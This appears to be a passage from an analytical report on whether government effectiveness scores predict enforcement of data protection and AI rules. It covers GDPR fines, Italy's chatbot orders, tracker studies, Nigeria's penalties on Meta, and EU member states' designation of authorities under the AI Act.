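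A company that looked only at the Commissioner's staff would wrongly expect strict enforcement. But recent fines alone might lead it to assume that the regulator could never threaten it, even though a new Commissioner could do so within a year with the same staff.

### Italy's cases against AI companies

Italy's authority had about 2.4 employees per million people in 2023, the fewest of the 11 larger authorities in the EDPB's data. Italy's government effectiveness score is also lower than Germany's and France's. Yet the authority acted against AI chatbots before its larger neighbours did.

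In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. At the end of March it issued a similar order against OpenAI over ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. In January 2025 the authority acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within days of its surge in popularity. The companies behind DeepSeek had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

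The one-stop-shop rule helps explain why Italy could move first. None of these companies had a main establishment in the EU when the Italian authority issued its orders, so the authority did not have to wait for a lead authority elsewhere. Every other national authority had the same freedom, but most used it more cautiously. An older comparison of the French and Italian authorities, which Sivan-Sevilla cites, found that their leaders had a decisive influence on what they regulated. Leadership is a plausible explanation here too, since Italy had neither an unusually large staff nor an unusually high score.

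The other authorities later coordinated their work. The EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023 and says it widened the group's mandate in 2025 to cover generative AI in general. The group deals with companies that have no establishment in Europe.

Italy's fines have been less successful than its early orders. The authority's order in the ChatGPT case changed the product within weeks. The fine in that case took 20 months, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The authority had fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, slightly more than the combined value of all 190 fines it issued in 2025. It also fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025.

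Higher courts can also restore an authority's proposed fine after a lower court reduces it. Denmark's authority proposed fining the furniture company ILVA about €200,700, but a district court set the fine at about €13,300. After a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a Danish high court raised it to the level the authority had proposed, the EDPB reports.

### Does national capacity work through agency budgets?

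A defender of the national scores could argue that a capable state collects more tax, hires better officials and can afford a stronger regulator. If so, differences between authorities might simply be how national capacity affects enforcement.

The first part of this argument has some support. Across the nine countries that appear in both the EDPB's staff data for the larger authorities and the earlier table of scores, the rank correlation between government effectiveness and staff per capita in 2023 is 0.43. But it falls to 0.19 without Ireland, which needs a large authority to lead its cross-border cases. Euronews (2025) reports that the Irish authority's staff grew from 213 in early 2024 to 251. That growth probably reflects the authority's workload more than the general quality of Ireland's government.

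Budget growth from 2020 to 2024 is even more weakly correlated with government effectiveness scores (−0.09 across 20 countries).

The second part of the argument, that more staff leads to more enforcement, has less support. Among the same nine countries, staff per person in 2023 had almost no correlation (0.02) with fines per person in 2025. Slovakia, which is not among the nine, issued more fines in 2025 than any other country, although its authority's budget grew by only 6% between 2020 and 2024.

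Nine countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and good government could also reduce fines by improving compliance. The two effects might cancel out. In a simple model, the correlation $r$ between the score and fines is:

$$r = ab + c$$

Here $a$ is the effect of national capacity on an authority's resources, $b$ is the effect of those resources on fines, and $c$ is the effect of capacity through every other route. Suppose $a$ is 0.43 and $b$ is a fairly large 0.5. Resources would then contribute about 0.2 to the correlation between capacity and fines. To produce the correlation of −0.39 found earlier for the number of fines, $c$ would have to be about −0.6, so capacity would have to reduce fines strongly through other routes. Better compliance could explain part of that reduction, but nobody has measured it well enough to say how much.

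National capacity might show more clearly in routine work. The EDPB published the average time that authorities took to close a complaint, which ranged from two months in Spain to 18 in Romania. Across the 13 EU countries with both figures, those with higher capacity scores tended to be faster (a correlation of 0.35). Adding Sweden, Spain, Slovakia and Romania at roughly their usual ranks raises the correlation to about 0.5, close to the threshold for significance. Like the experiment with undeliverable letters, this measures how quickly an office processes ordinary cases. Speed is only a partial sign of good enforcement, because an authority can close complaints quickly by dismissing them.

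National law can also limit an authority regardless of its budget. Slovenia's authority could not impose fines under the GDPR until parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and Czechia's cannot fine public bodies at all. Such restrictions would not necessarily lower a country's government effectiveness score, but they matter greatly for predicting whether its authority could fine a ministry for misusing AI.

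## Do the scores predict more outside Europe?

Correlations with governance scores should be easier to detect outside Europe, because countries there differ far more than EU members do, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The scores probably help predict which countries have a regulator with money and staff, but they are much less useful for predicting what that regulator will do. Singapore's government effectiveness score is among the highest in the world, yet its privacy regulator has done little about websites that track their visitors. Nigeria scores about −1, but it imposed a $220 million penalty on Meta in 2024.

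A worldwide correlation could hide this weakness. Suppose 100 countries are split evenly between high and low scores. 45 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers have a working authority, and every working authority takes ten actions a year. The high scorers then average nine actions and the low scorers four, and the correlation between the score and the number of actions is 0.52. This fairly strong correlation arises only because more of the low scorers lack a working authority. The score would not help a company choose between two countries that both have one.

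### From a law to a working authority

Most countries now have a data protection law. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* counts 172 by March 2025, with an average of 5.4 new ones a year since 2020. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* uses a longer list of jurisdictions and finds laws in 179 of 240, covering about 80% of the world's population.

Passing a law takes little capacity. Somalia, which has one of the lowest government effectiveness scores in the world, passed a data protection law and created an authority in 2023. The United States scores well but has no general federal privacy law, although California and other states have their own.

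Working authorities are harder to count. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of data protection authorities, had 137 members in 2022. Greenleaf's figures imply that about 160 countries had a law by the end of that year, so at least 23 of them had no authority in the Assembly. The actual number was higher because some countries have several members. But membership is voluntary, so some of these countries may have had an authority that never joined.

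Some countries also wait years between passing a law and opening an office. Indonesia passed its law in 2022, and Simpson lists its agency among the recently created ones. Ghana scores lower than Indonesia on government effectiveness but set up its commission under a 2012 law. Even checking which offices exist can take years. Dixon and Emerson (2024), in *Global Visualization of Countries with Data Privacy Laws, Treaties, or Conventions*, describe a project whose office visits and interviews ran from January 2020 to April 2024, ending in Mongolia, where the authority is part of the Human Rights Commission.

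The best global data on what authorities have and do come from the Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024), which asked members about 2022. Seventy-eight replied:

| What the authorities reported | Share of the 78 |
|---|---:|
| Can compel firms to provide information | 94% |
| Can order a firm to comply | 92% |
| Can carry out mandatory on-site searches | 84% |
| Impose fines or penalties | 74% |
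| Have fewer than 50 staff | 42% |
| Have a budget below $1 million | 31% |
| Accepted fewer than 50 cases for investigation | 29% |

Nearly all of these authorities have strong powers on paper, so those powers can't explain much of the difference in what they do. Their staff ranged from two people to more than 1,000, and their cases from none to more than 30,000, although authorities disagree about what counts as an investigation. In an earlier census, from 2017, authorities had larger budgets and more staff in countries with larger GDPs and populations. If a governance score predicts an authority's size, that might therefore be mainly because richer countries score higher.

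The census publishes totals instead of figures for each country, so nobody can test governance scores against it without the original answers. Also, 59 members did not reply, so the share of all members that impose fines could be anywhere from 42%, if none of those 59 do, to 85%, if all of them do. The weakest offices may have been the least able to fill in a long questionnaire, in which case the census makes regulators look better equipped than they are. Only 36 of the 78 members that replied were from outside Europe.

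### Website trackers in ten countries

External tests avoid the problem of missing replies. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) measured how many trackers websites load in ten countries. In January 2025 they set up identical virtual machines in each country. Every machine visited the same 525 globally popular sites, and each machine outside the United States also visited 525 popular local sites. A browser extension watched each page for 60 seconds and recorded connections to known advertising, analytics and social media trackers. The software never clicked on a cookie banner, so it should have found few trackers in countries where a site needs consent before it tracks anyone ("opt-in").

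Of the 9,975 visits, 9,488 succeeded. The table covers the 420 global sites that loaded in all ten countries, and adds the researchers' own rating of how actively each country enforces its privacy law. The figure for the middle six countries is an average calculated from their published figures.

| Country | Consent rule | Enforcement rating | Average trackers per site |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Germany | Opt-in | High | 4.2 |
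| Spain | Opt-in | High | 5.3 |
| South Korea | Opt-in | Medium | about 9.1 |
| Canada | Opt-out | Medium | about 9.1 |
| Singapore | Opt-in | Low | about 9.1 |
| South Africa | Opt-in | Low | about 9.1 |
| Brazil | Opt-in | Low | about 9.1 |
| India | Opt-in | Low | about 9.1 |
| Australia | Opt-out | Medium | 11.2 |
| United States (California) | Opt-out | Medium | 11.7 |

The gap was wider on local sites. Only 44.6% of popular German sites contacted any tracker, compared with 96.0% of Australian ones.

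Yu and colleagues describe the German authorities as among the most active in the EU, with a tradition of enforcement dating to the 1970s. They rate Singapore and South Africa low because both have had privacy laws for more than a decade without strongly enforcing people's consent choices. This rating is a little harsh on South Africa, which passed its law in 2013 but only brought the main provisions into force in 2020 and began enforcing them in 2021.

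These ratings correlate weakly with the governance scores. Across the ten countries, the rank correlation between government effectiveness and the enforcement rating is 0.23, using each country's approximate usual rank for government effectiveness. Singapore has the best score but a low rating, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.51. Neither correlation is statistically significant in such a small sample, where the threshold is about 0.65. The ratings are also the researchers' judgement, based mostly on well-known cases.

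The tracker counts don't depend on that judgement, and they fit the scores even less well. If the middle six countries count as tied, countries with better scores had slightly more tracking (a correlation of 0.30), mainly because Australia and the United States score well but let sites track people until they object. Comparing only the seven opt-in countries removes that legal difference, but high-scoring Singapore and South Korea still fall in the same middle group as Brazil, India and South Africa.

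Practice can fall far short of a strict law, even in a well-run state. In South Korea, about 76% of local sites contacted a tracker, and 1.8% showed a cookie banner.

Germany's low count may reflect little of its own capacity, since many companies treat the EU as a single block. Of the 72 global sites that showed a banner in exactly two of the ten countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain. The "high" rating for both countries also relies partly on a total for the whole EU, 833 fines worth about €3 billion. *RegTrack* (2026), which visited 743 sites at the same time from eight locations, found low tracking before consent in France, Germany and Ireland. On sites without a visible banner, it counted 8 to 10 tracking domains from EU locations and 37 to 58 from the others, which included Singapore and Mumbai. Much of the EU's advantage disappeared once the visitor clicked "Accept".

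Neither study can show that enforcement caused the difference. Yu and colleagues also note that a virtual machine in a data centre may not receive the same content as a local user, and that a tracker may delete the data it receives. But both studies suggest that EU membership matters more for tracking than the quality of a country's government.

### Why Singapore's score misleads

Singapore's regulator does act on data security. In 2019 it imposed fines totalling S$1 million after hackers stole the records of about 1.5 million patients from a public healthcare group. So its low rating from Yu and colleagues applies only to cases where a regulator has to challenge the advertising business.

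The government is also quick to use another internet law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, which lets ministers order people and platforms to post corrections. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, the comparison of misinformation laws, reports that Singapore had issued 146 correction directions in 92 cases by July 2026. Several went to the same small group of respondents, which critics regard as selective.

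A state that can do this could surely investigate a few hundred websites. Singapore's score probably reflects its capacity accurately, but a company that used it to predict privacy enforcement would have been wrong.

### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Nigeria is the most striking case of enforcement despite low scores. Its competition and consumer agency and its data protection authority spent 38 months investigating WhatsApp's privacy policy. In July 2024 the competition agency ordered Meta, WhatsApp's owner, to pay $220 million, finding that the company had taken Nigerians' data without proper consent and treated them worse than users elsewhere. Meta appealed, but in April 2025 a tribunal upheld the penalty and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation.

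Two other agencies also had cases against Meta. The data protection commission imposed a $32.8 million penalty in February 2025, and the advertising regulator sought $37.5 million over unapproved adverts. Meta said in court papers that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. In October 2025 lawyers for Meta and the data protection commission told a court that they were settling the commission's case.

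The commission's penalty alone was slightly more than all the GDPR fines Sweden had imposed since 2018. Nigeria also investigated a global company, reached a decision and defended it on appeal, all steps at which enforcement often fails. Its general score did not predict this. But one case against a famous and wealthy company does not show that Nigeria enforces its rules widely, and a government short of revenue has an obvious reason to start with Meta. Nigeria has also pursued domestic firms, including a bank it fined about 556 million naira (roughly $350,000) in 2024.

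Brazil also scores below the world average, and Yu and colleagues rate its enforcement low because its sanctions mostly concern data breaches. Yet its data protection authority provided one of the clearest cases of a regulator changing how a large company trains its models. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day, and Meta stopped. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier for them to object.

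Kenya took longer to enforce its rules against Worldcoin, a project that pays people in cryptocurrency for a scan of their eyes, and its data protection office could not do so alone. The office told the company to stop in May 2023, but the scans continued until the government suspended the project in August. In May 2025 a court ordered the company to delete the data.

### Market size and local presence

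These cases make more sense if enforcement depends partly on what a company stands to lose. A foreign company can ignore a penalty or leave the country. It has a financial reason to obey when:

$$F + C < qL$$

Here $F$ is the fine, $C$ is the cost of following the rule, $L$ is the profit the company would lose if the state shut it out, and $q$ is the chance that the state would do so. Suppose a country has 50 million users who would each bring the company $3 in profit a year for ten years. Then $L$ is $1.5 billion. If the company sees a 20% chance of a ban, its expected loss is $300 million, so it would pay a $220 million fine as long as compliance costs less than $80 million. In a country with two million such users, $L$ is $60 million, and the company would not pay more than that even if a ban were certain.

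The numbers are invented, and real companies also care about their reputation and about setting a precedent. But the inequality shows why a state with a low score and a huge population may have more power over a platform than a well-run small one. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and its threats are credible because it blocked Twitter for seven months in 2021 and 2022. Nigeria restored access after Twitter agreed to conditions, including setting up a local legal entity.

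A local office matters because courts can freeze the company's bank accounts and summon its managers. Clearview AI could ignore its fines in the EU because it had no office there. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, formerly Twitter, after the company closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. The court had already frozen local accounts, including those of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. X then named a representative and paid about 28.6 million reais in fines, and the court lifted the block in October.

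A government that can block a service can also use that power to censor, and governments with few checks on them may find it easiest to use. Government effectiveness scores measure neither the power to block services nor the size of a country's market. A government enforcing AI rules is likely to have more leverage over some companies than others. A firm that sells a chatbot to millions of Nigerians has a reason to negotiate, but one that has released its model's weights for anyone to download may have no customers or staff in Nigeria.

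### Early enforcement of AI rules in South Korea and China

South Korea's government effectiveness score is well above China's, but China was the first of the two to act against companies under its AI rules.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The government imposes no fines during an initial grace period, and even afterwards the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Amazon's cloud business has praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries, according to the Korean news report *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). The Act could affect Amazon, so its praise is better evidence that industry is comfortable with the approach than that the approach works.

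Companies are at least asking about the rules. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) in the newspaper Electronic Times. Of these, 212 were about the duty to disclose AI use and 117 were about whether a system counted as high-impact. The ministry's guidelines let a company use an invisible watermark, but the company must then also tell users in text or speech that AI made the content, so some companies see little point in using one. A law professor quoted in the article wants binding legislation to define high-impact AI more clearly, because people can reasonably disagree about what it covers.

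The grace period ends in January 2027. The main employers' federation has asked the government to extend it, arguing that officials have not settled the detailed criteria, according to 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, from the same newspaper. If the government agrees, South Korea could go longer without issuing any fines under the Act, regardless of how capable its regulators are.

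China's rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since September 2025. In November the national internet regulator announced action against apps that had broken them, but did not disclose how many. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* reports that in April 2026 the regulator named three platforms (Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI), issued warnings and ordered them to fix the problem. All three belong to ByteDance, TikTok's original parent company and one of China's largest technology firms. The regulator reports much larger numbers for its broader campaigns, but these mix labelling failures with other offences.

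Two countries are too few to establish a correlation, and warnings are a mild sanction. But the comparison shows how much early enforcement depends on timing and policy. South Korea decided to wait, which a score for general effectiveness could not have predicted.

Enforcement can also grow much faster than a governance score changes. South Korean police received 156 reports of sexual deepfakes in 2021 and 812 in the first nine months of 2024, when they set up a dedicated task force. They caught 387 suspects in those nine months. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* contrasts this with about 16 arrests from 793 reports over the previous three years. That comparison may overstate the increase, because police can identify a suspect without arresting anyone. More public attention also led to more reports. Still, an increase this large suggests that a special unit with a clear priority can matter more than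 a small difference in the national score.

### Do developing countries write AI laws they cannot enforce?

Shoumya Chowdhury and Anmita Das, two former civil servants from Bangladesh, argue that many developing countries are copying European AI rules without the institutions to enforce them. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, give four main examples:

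- Bangladesh's AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems. Chowdhury and Das expect its new data authority to begin with about a dozen officials on loan from the information technology ministry, most of whom know nothing about machine learning.
- Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, and its cabinet approved it in February 2026. The Responsible AI Office that it promised does not exist.
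- Rwanda's policy would cost about $76.5 million over five years. By 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million, less than 2% of that.
- Indonesia's strategy of 2020 called for an AI ethics council, which still does not exist.

The paper's strongest point is that officials cannot check an impact assessment without knowing how to do one, and new regulatory agencies in Bangladesh usually start with staff on temporary transfer. The paper also cites the AGILE Index, a ranking of AI governance, in which middle-income countries trail richer ones by over 40 percentage points on putting rules into practice.

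Their examples fit the title less well, because all four are policies or strategies, which seldom bind companies. Ghana's missing office shows that the government has not carried out its own plan, but Ghana might still be able to enforce an AI law if it had one. Rwanda and Indonesia score above the world average on governance and Bangladesh well below it, yet none of the three had its planned body in place. Chowdhury and Das also note that most EU members missed their own deadline for naming AI authorities, which suggests that a late start is a poor sign of a weak state.

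An office would not be enough if nobody knew how to complain to it. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026), in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, examine a framework that governments and donors have used more than 120 times to rate national cybersecurity. Assessors mostly interview officials, companies and organised civil society, so a country can improve its rating by passing a data protection law that ordinary people have never heard of. In Jordan, for example, a domestic worker may not know that the living room camera sends video to someone's phone, or which authority could help. Albayaydh and Flechais draw on their own fieldwork there and on studies from Kenya and China, which show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

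### When visible enforcement depends on good records

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* warns that its most detailed cases come from places that report a great deal, particularly Singapore and the European Commission. Researchers can count only the enforcement they can see, so they may find more of it where administrators keep good records, even if other countries enforce just as much.

This can create a correlation with capacity out of nothing. If $E$ is the true number of actions, $R$ is the share that becomes public and $O$ is the number that researchers observe, then $O = E \times R$, or in logarithms:

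$$\log O = \log E + \log R$$

Suppose a governance score is unrelated to true enforcement, $E$, but correlates at 0.6 with $\log R$, where $R$ is the share of enforcement that becomes public. If $\log E$ and $\log R$ are independent and have equal variance, the score will correlate with the logarithm of observed enforcement at $0.6/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.42. With 100 countries, that correlation would be highly significant, but only because well-run states publish more.

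The gaps in the records are large enough for this to matter. In the Global Privacy Assembly's census, 76% of authorities said they publish decisions or similar documents, but 61% of those had no central place to find them. China's regulator did not say how many apps it acted against in November 2025. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* plans to rely less on English sources because they may under-represent some countries.

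News coverage can bias the counts in the opposite direction. Nigeria's penalty against Meta made headlines around the world, but a routine order against a Nigerian lender would not have. A researcher who relied on international news might therefore overrate countries that penalize famous companies. Measuring websites directly, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids both problems for violations that a browser can detect. For other violations, researchers could ask a sample of authorities in each region for their complete case lists and check how many of those cases were already public. That would give an estimate of $R$, which they could use to correct the counts before comparing them with any score.

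## Do the scores predict which EU countries are ready to enforce the AI Act?

The scores have not predicted this so far. In June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had named both kinds of authority that the AI Act requires, and government effectiveness scores were little better than chance at predicting which ones. Denmark has the highest score of the 21 countries in the earlier table, and it passed its law before any other member state. But when the Act's transparency rules took effect in August, Denmark had not decided who would enforce them.

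### What authorities can enforce in December 2026

The Act's rules take effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved some of the dates. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Eight prohibited practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | February 2025 |
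| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026) |
| Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of content from systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
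| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the prohibitions. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports the dates for marking, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* reports those for high-risk systems.

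The transparency rules affect the most businesses today. For example, a shop whose cameras read customers' emotions to choose which adverts to show them must put up a sign saying so. Businesses that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (高雅, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 2026).

Authorities cannot yet use the Act's high-risk rules to stop biased hiring software, so they have to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU blame the changes to the Act on late technical standards as well as delays in setting up national authorities.

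### Which countries have named an authority

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country still needs national laws to name its authorities and set penalties. The deadline for both was 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Cullen International's *EU AI Act implementation* (2025) compared 18 countries that September and found that only a few had named their authorities.

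The next table shows how far 21 countries had got in naming authorities to enforce the AI Act by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The first nine had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The other 12 had published a proposal, made an announcement or named only one of the two. The scores are the ones used earlier for GDPR fines.

| Country | Government effectiveness | Main market surveillance authority | Legal basis |
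|---|---:|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.11 | Agency for Digital Government | Law in force since August 2025 |
| Ireland | 1.77 | 15 existing bodies | Statutory instrument, 2025 |
| Finland | 1.61 | Several existing bodies | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Lithuania | 1.04 | Communications regulator | Designated |
| Italy | 0.60 | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law in force since October 2025 |
| Cyprus | 0.57 | Commissioner of Communications | Designated |
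| Hungary | 0.43 | Minister for Enterprise Development | Government decree, 2025 |
| Malta | 0.36 | Digital Innovation Authority | Designated |
| Slovenia | – | Communications regulator | Law in force since November 2025 |
| Luxembourg | 1.94 | Data protection authority | Bill, December 2024 |
| Netherlands | 1.50 | Ten existing bodies | Draft law, April 2026 |
| Czechia | 1.25 | Telecommunications regulator | Bill |
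| Germany | 1.06 | Federal Network Agency | Bill, February 2026 |
| France | 1.05 | Consumer protection directorate and others | Bill |
| Latvia | 0.47 | 12 to 14 bodies | Government report |
| Poland | 0.26 | New AI commission | Bill, passed by the lower house in June 2026 |
| Portugal | – | Communications regulator | Announcement, September 2025 |
| Romania | – | Communications regulator | Government memorandum, March 2026 |
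| Slovakia | – | Office for Digital Integrity | Draft law |
| Spain | – | AI Supervisory Agency | Agency created in 2023, bill pending |
| Sweden | – | Post and Telecom Authority | Government proposal |

Estonia (1.39), Austria (1.29), Belgium (1.11), Croatia (0.81), Greece (0.23) and Bulgaria (−0.21) had appointed neither authority. Bulgaria issued the most GDPR fines per person of the 21 countries with scores, so an active data protection authority doesn't guarantee quick preparation for AI.

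Other lists give different answers. The European Commission publishes a list of the single points of contact that countries have notified. In April 2026 it showed five confirmed contacts, three awaiting a final national decision and 19 blanks. The entries for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were blank, although the Future of Life Institute counts them among the nine ready countries. Latvia had a confirmed contact but had otherwise got no further than a report. The Commission's list partly measures how promptly governments notify Brussels.

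A third count looks more encouraging. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) describes a database with 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries. That total is hard to use because Ireland alone has named 15. The database also lists Austria, Belgium and Estonia as having centralised supervision, although the Future of Life Institute had found in June that none of the three had appointed an authority. The database probably mixes expected authorities with appointed ones.

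None of these sources shows whether the authorities have enough money. The Act requires countries to give them adequate staff, funds and technical resources, but neither the Future of Life Institute's table nor the Commission's list includes budgets or staff numbers. A country can name an authority at almost no cost. All 27 countries have listed their existing bodies that protect fundamental rights, as the Act also requires. The lists range from one body (Hungary and Latvia) to 20 (Belgium, Germany and Spain), but the number of bodies doesn't measure how well a country protects rights.

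### Early and late countries compared

The scores can be tested on pairs of countries. Eight of the 21 countries with scores had named both authorities and 13 had not, which makes 104 possible pairs of one ready and one unready country. If the scores predicted readiness well, the ready country would nearly always have the higher score. It does in 56 pairs:

$$\frac{56}{8 \times 13} \approx 0.54$$

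A coin toss would give 0.5. With so few countries, the figure would have to reach about 0.76 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible. The average scores are also close, at 1.06 for the countries that had named both authorities, 1.08 for those partway there and 0.77 for those that had appointed none. Greece and Bulgaria account for the lower average in the last group, which also includes Estonia, Austria and Belgium, all of which score higher than Germany and France.

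Even this small advantage disappears if Germany counts as ready and Denmark does not. Denmark's law covers only part of the Act, as the next section explains. Germany's implementing law passed the upper house of parliament in July, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. With both countries reclassified, the ready country has the higher score in only 47 of the 104 pairs, or 45%.

Population predicts readiness slightly better than the scores do. The ready country is the smaller one in 70 of the original 104 pairs (67%). Across all 27 member states the figure is about 72%, just below the 74% needed for significance. Eight of the nine ready countries have fewer than 10 million people. Small countries may be ready sooner because they have fewer ministries and regulators that want a share of the work. Federal countries may also take longer to agree, and none of the three in the EU (Germany, Austria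 and Belgium) had finished by June.

Speed can also be a poor sign of quality. Hungary was probably quick because its government could appoint one of its own ministers by decree. The Act requires enforcement authorities to be independent and impartial, so a minister is an odd choice. The Netherlands is late, but its draft law divides the work among ten regulators that already know their industries. Spain opened a specialised AI agency in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, but counts as only partly ready because its parliament has not passed the rest of the law.

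### What Denmark lacked in August 2026

Denmark's parliament adopted its law implementing the AI Act on 8 May 2025, and PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* calls it the first in the EU. Italy's law took effect two months after Denmark's, although the Future of Life Institute calls Italy's the first.

The law, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), lets the authorities demand information, enter business premises without a court order and examine an AI system on the spot, with police help if necessary. They can also order a company to comply and temporarily ban a system that may be dangerous. Fining a company normally requires a court case, unless the company admits guilt and the minister has allowed a fixed penalty for that kind of case. Danish fines for AI may therefore depend on judges,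 as GDPR fines already do.

But the law names market surveillance authorities only for prohibited practices. The Agency for Digital Government handles five of these practices, including manipulation and social scoring. The data protection authority handles two, crime prediction and sorting people by biometric data. The Court Administration covers the courts' own use of prohibited AI outside their judicial work.

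The government planned to cover the high-risk rules in a later bill, according to a summary of consultation responses on eu.dk. That bill went out for consultation in September 2025 and, according to Danske Regioner (2025), the association of Danish regions, was meant to take effect on 2 August 2026. The government introduced it, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March.

On 2 August 2026, Denmark had authorities, inspection powers and penalties for prohibited practices, but no authority for the transparency rules. The Agency for Digital Government could enter the offices of a company that used AI to read its employees' emotions, but nobody was responsible under the AI Act for stopping a company that published a deepfake without a label. Denmark also had no authority for high-risk systems, but that gap did no immediate harm because the EU had postponed those rules.

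B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the ministry told the news agency Ritzau it was still working on the appointments and expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, chair of the Data Ethics Council, said in the article that citizens who spot an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. A director at the Confederation of Danish Industry pointed out that companies cannot postpone their own compliance until the next parliamentary year.

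The delay doesn't show that Danish officials are incapable. In September the Agency for Digital Government reported in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices. Where Danish law had assigned enforcement to an authority, that authority was at work within about a year. Denmark's high score may well describe its civil service fairly, but it could not have been used to predict the timing of an election.

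### Does an early start lead to enforcement?

Research on other EU laws suggests that capacity affects whether governments meet their obligations. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann, Panke and Sprungk, 2010) analysed more than 6,300 violations of EU law by member states in the Commission's infringement records. Small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best, and politically powerful countries broke the rules most often.

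The first results under the AI Act fit the claim about size better than the claim about bureaucracies. Four of the five most populous members (Germany, France, Spain and Poland) had not named both authorities by June. One explanation is power, which in this research means that a government can better withstand a dispute with the Commission. But Germany's delay may have more to do with its legislative process. The Commission may open infringement procedures against countries that have not named an authority. Infringement records have the same weakness as GDPR fines, because they include only the violations that the Commission noticed and chose to pursue.

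A government that meets its obligations on paper may still not enforce the rules. *Decoupling Practical and Legal Compliance* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2016) distinguishes legal compliance (national law matches the EU's requirements) from practical compliance (people apply the rules). It compares the two in four policy areas and finds that they can diverge. Naming an AI authority counts as legal compliance.

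Legal compliance can be a misleading sign of enforcement. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2008) grouped 19 countries by how they had handled EU social policy directives. In one group, the "world of dead letters", governments may write the rules into national law, but authorities then fail to apply them properly. This group contained Czechia, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovakia and Slovenia. By June 2026, four of these six (Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Slovenia) had named both AI authorities, compared with only two (Denmark and Finland) of the other 12 countries in the study that are still EU members.

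Those classifications are almost twenty years old and concern workplace rules, so they don't show that the same four countries will neglect AI rules. Italy's data protection authority was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. But if early designation were a good sign of later enforcement, we would expect fewer of the early countries to come from the group with the worst record of putting rules into practice.

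Countries that start late can also become active enforcers. Slovenia's data protection authority could not impose GDPR fines until 2023, but by 2025 it was among the authorities that issued many small ones. A country must designate an authority before it can enforce the AI Act, but most will probably have done so by the time the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. After that, what each authority can do will matter much more than when it was named.

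### The AI Office

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so people in Denmark and Bulgaria get the same protection from it, whatever their governments' scores. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the expansion of the Office's role among the main changes in the Omnibus. National authorities can ask for advice from a panel of independent scientists that the Commission selects, as Marcelin notes, so their expertise will also depend partly on the EU.

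The Office can now demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, order changes, restrict a model's access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined simply for refusing a request for information. The Commission has opened three channels for reporting problems: one for the public, one for companies that build on other companies' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

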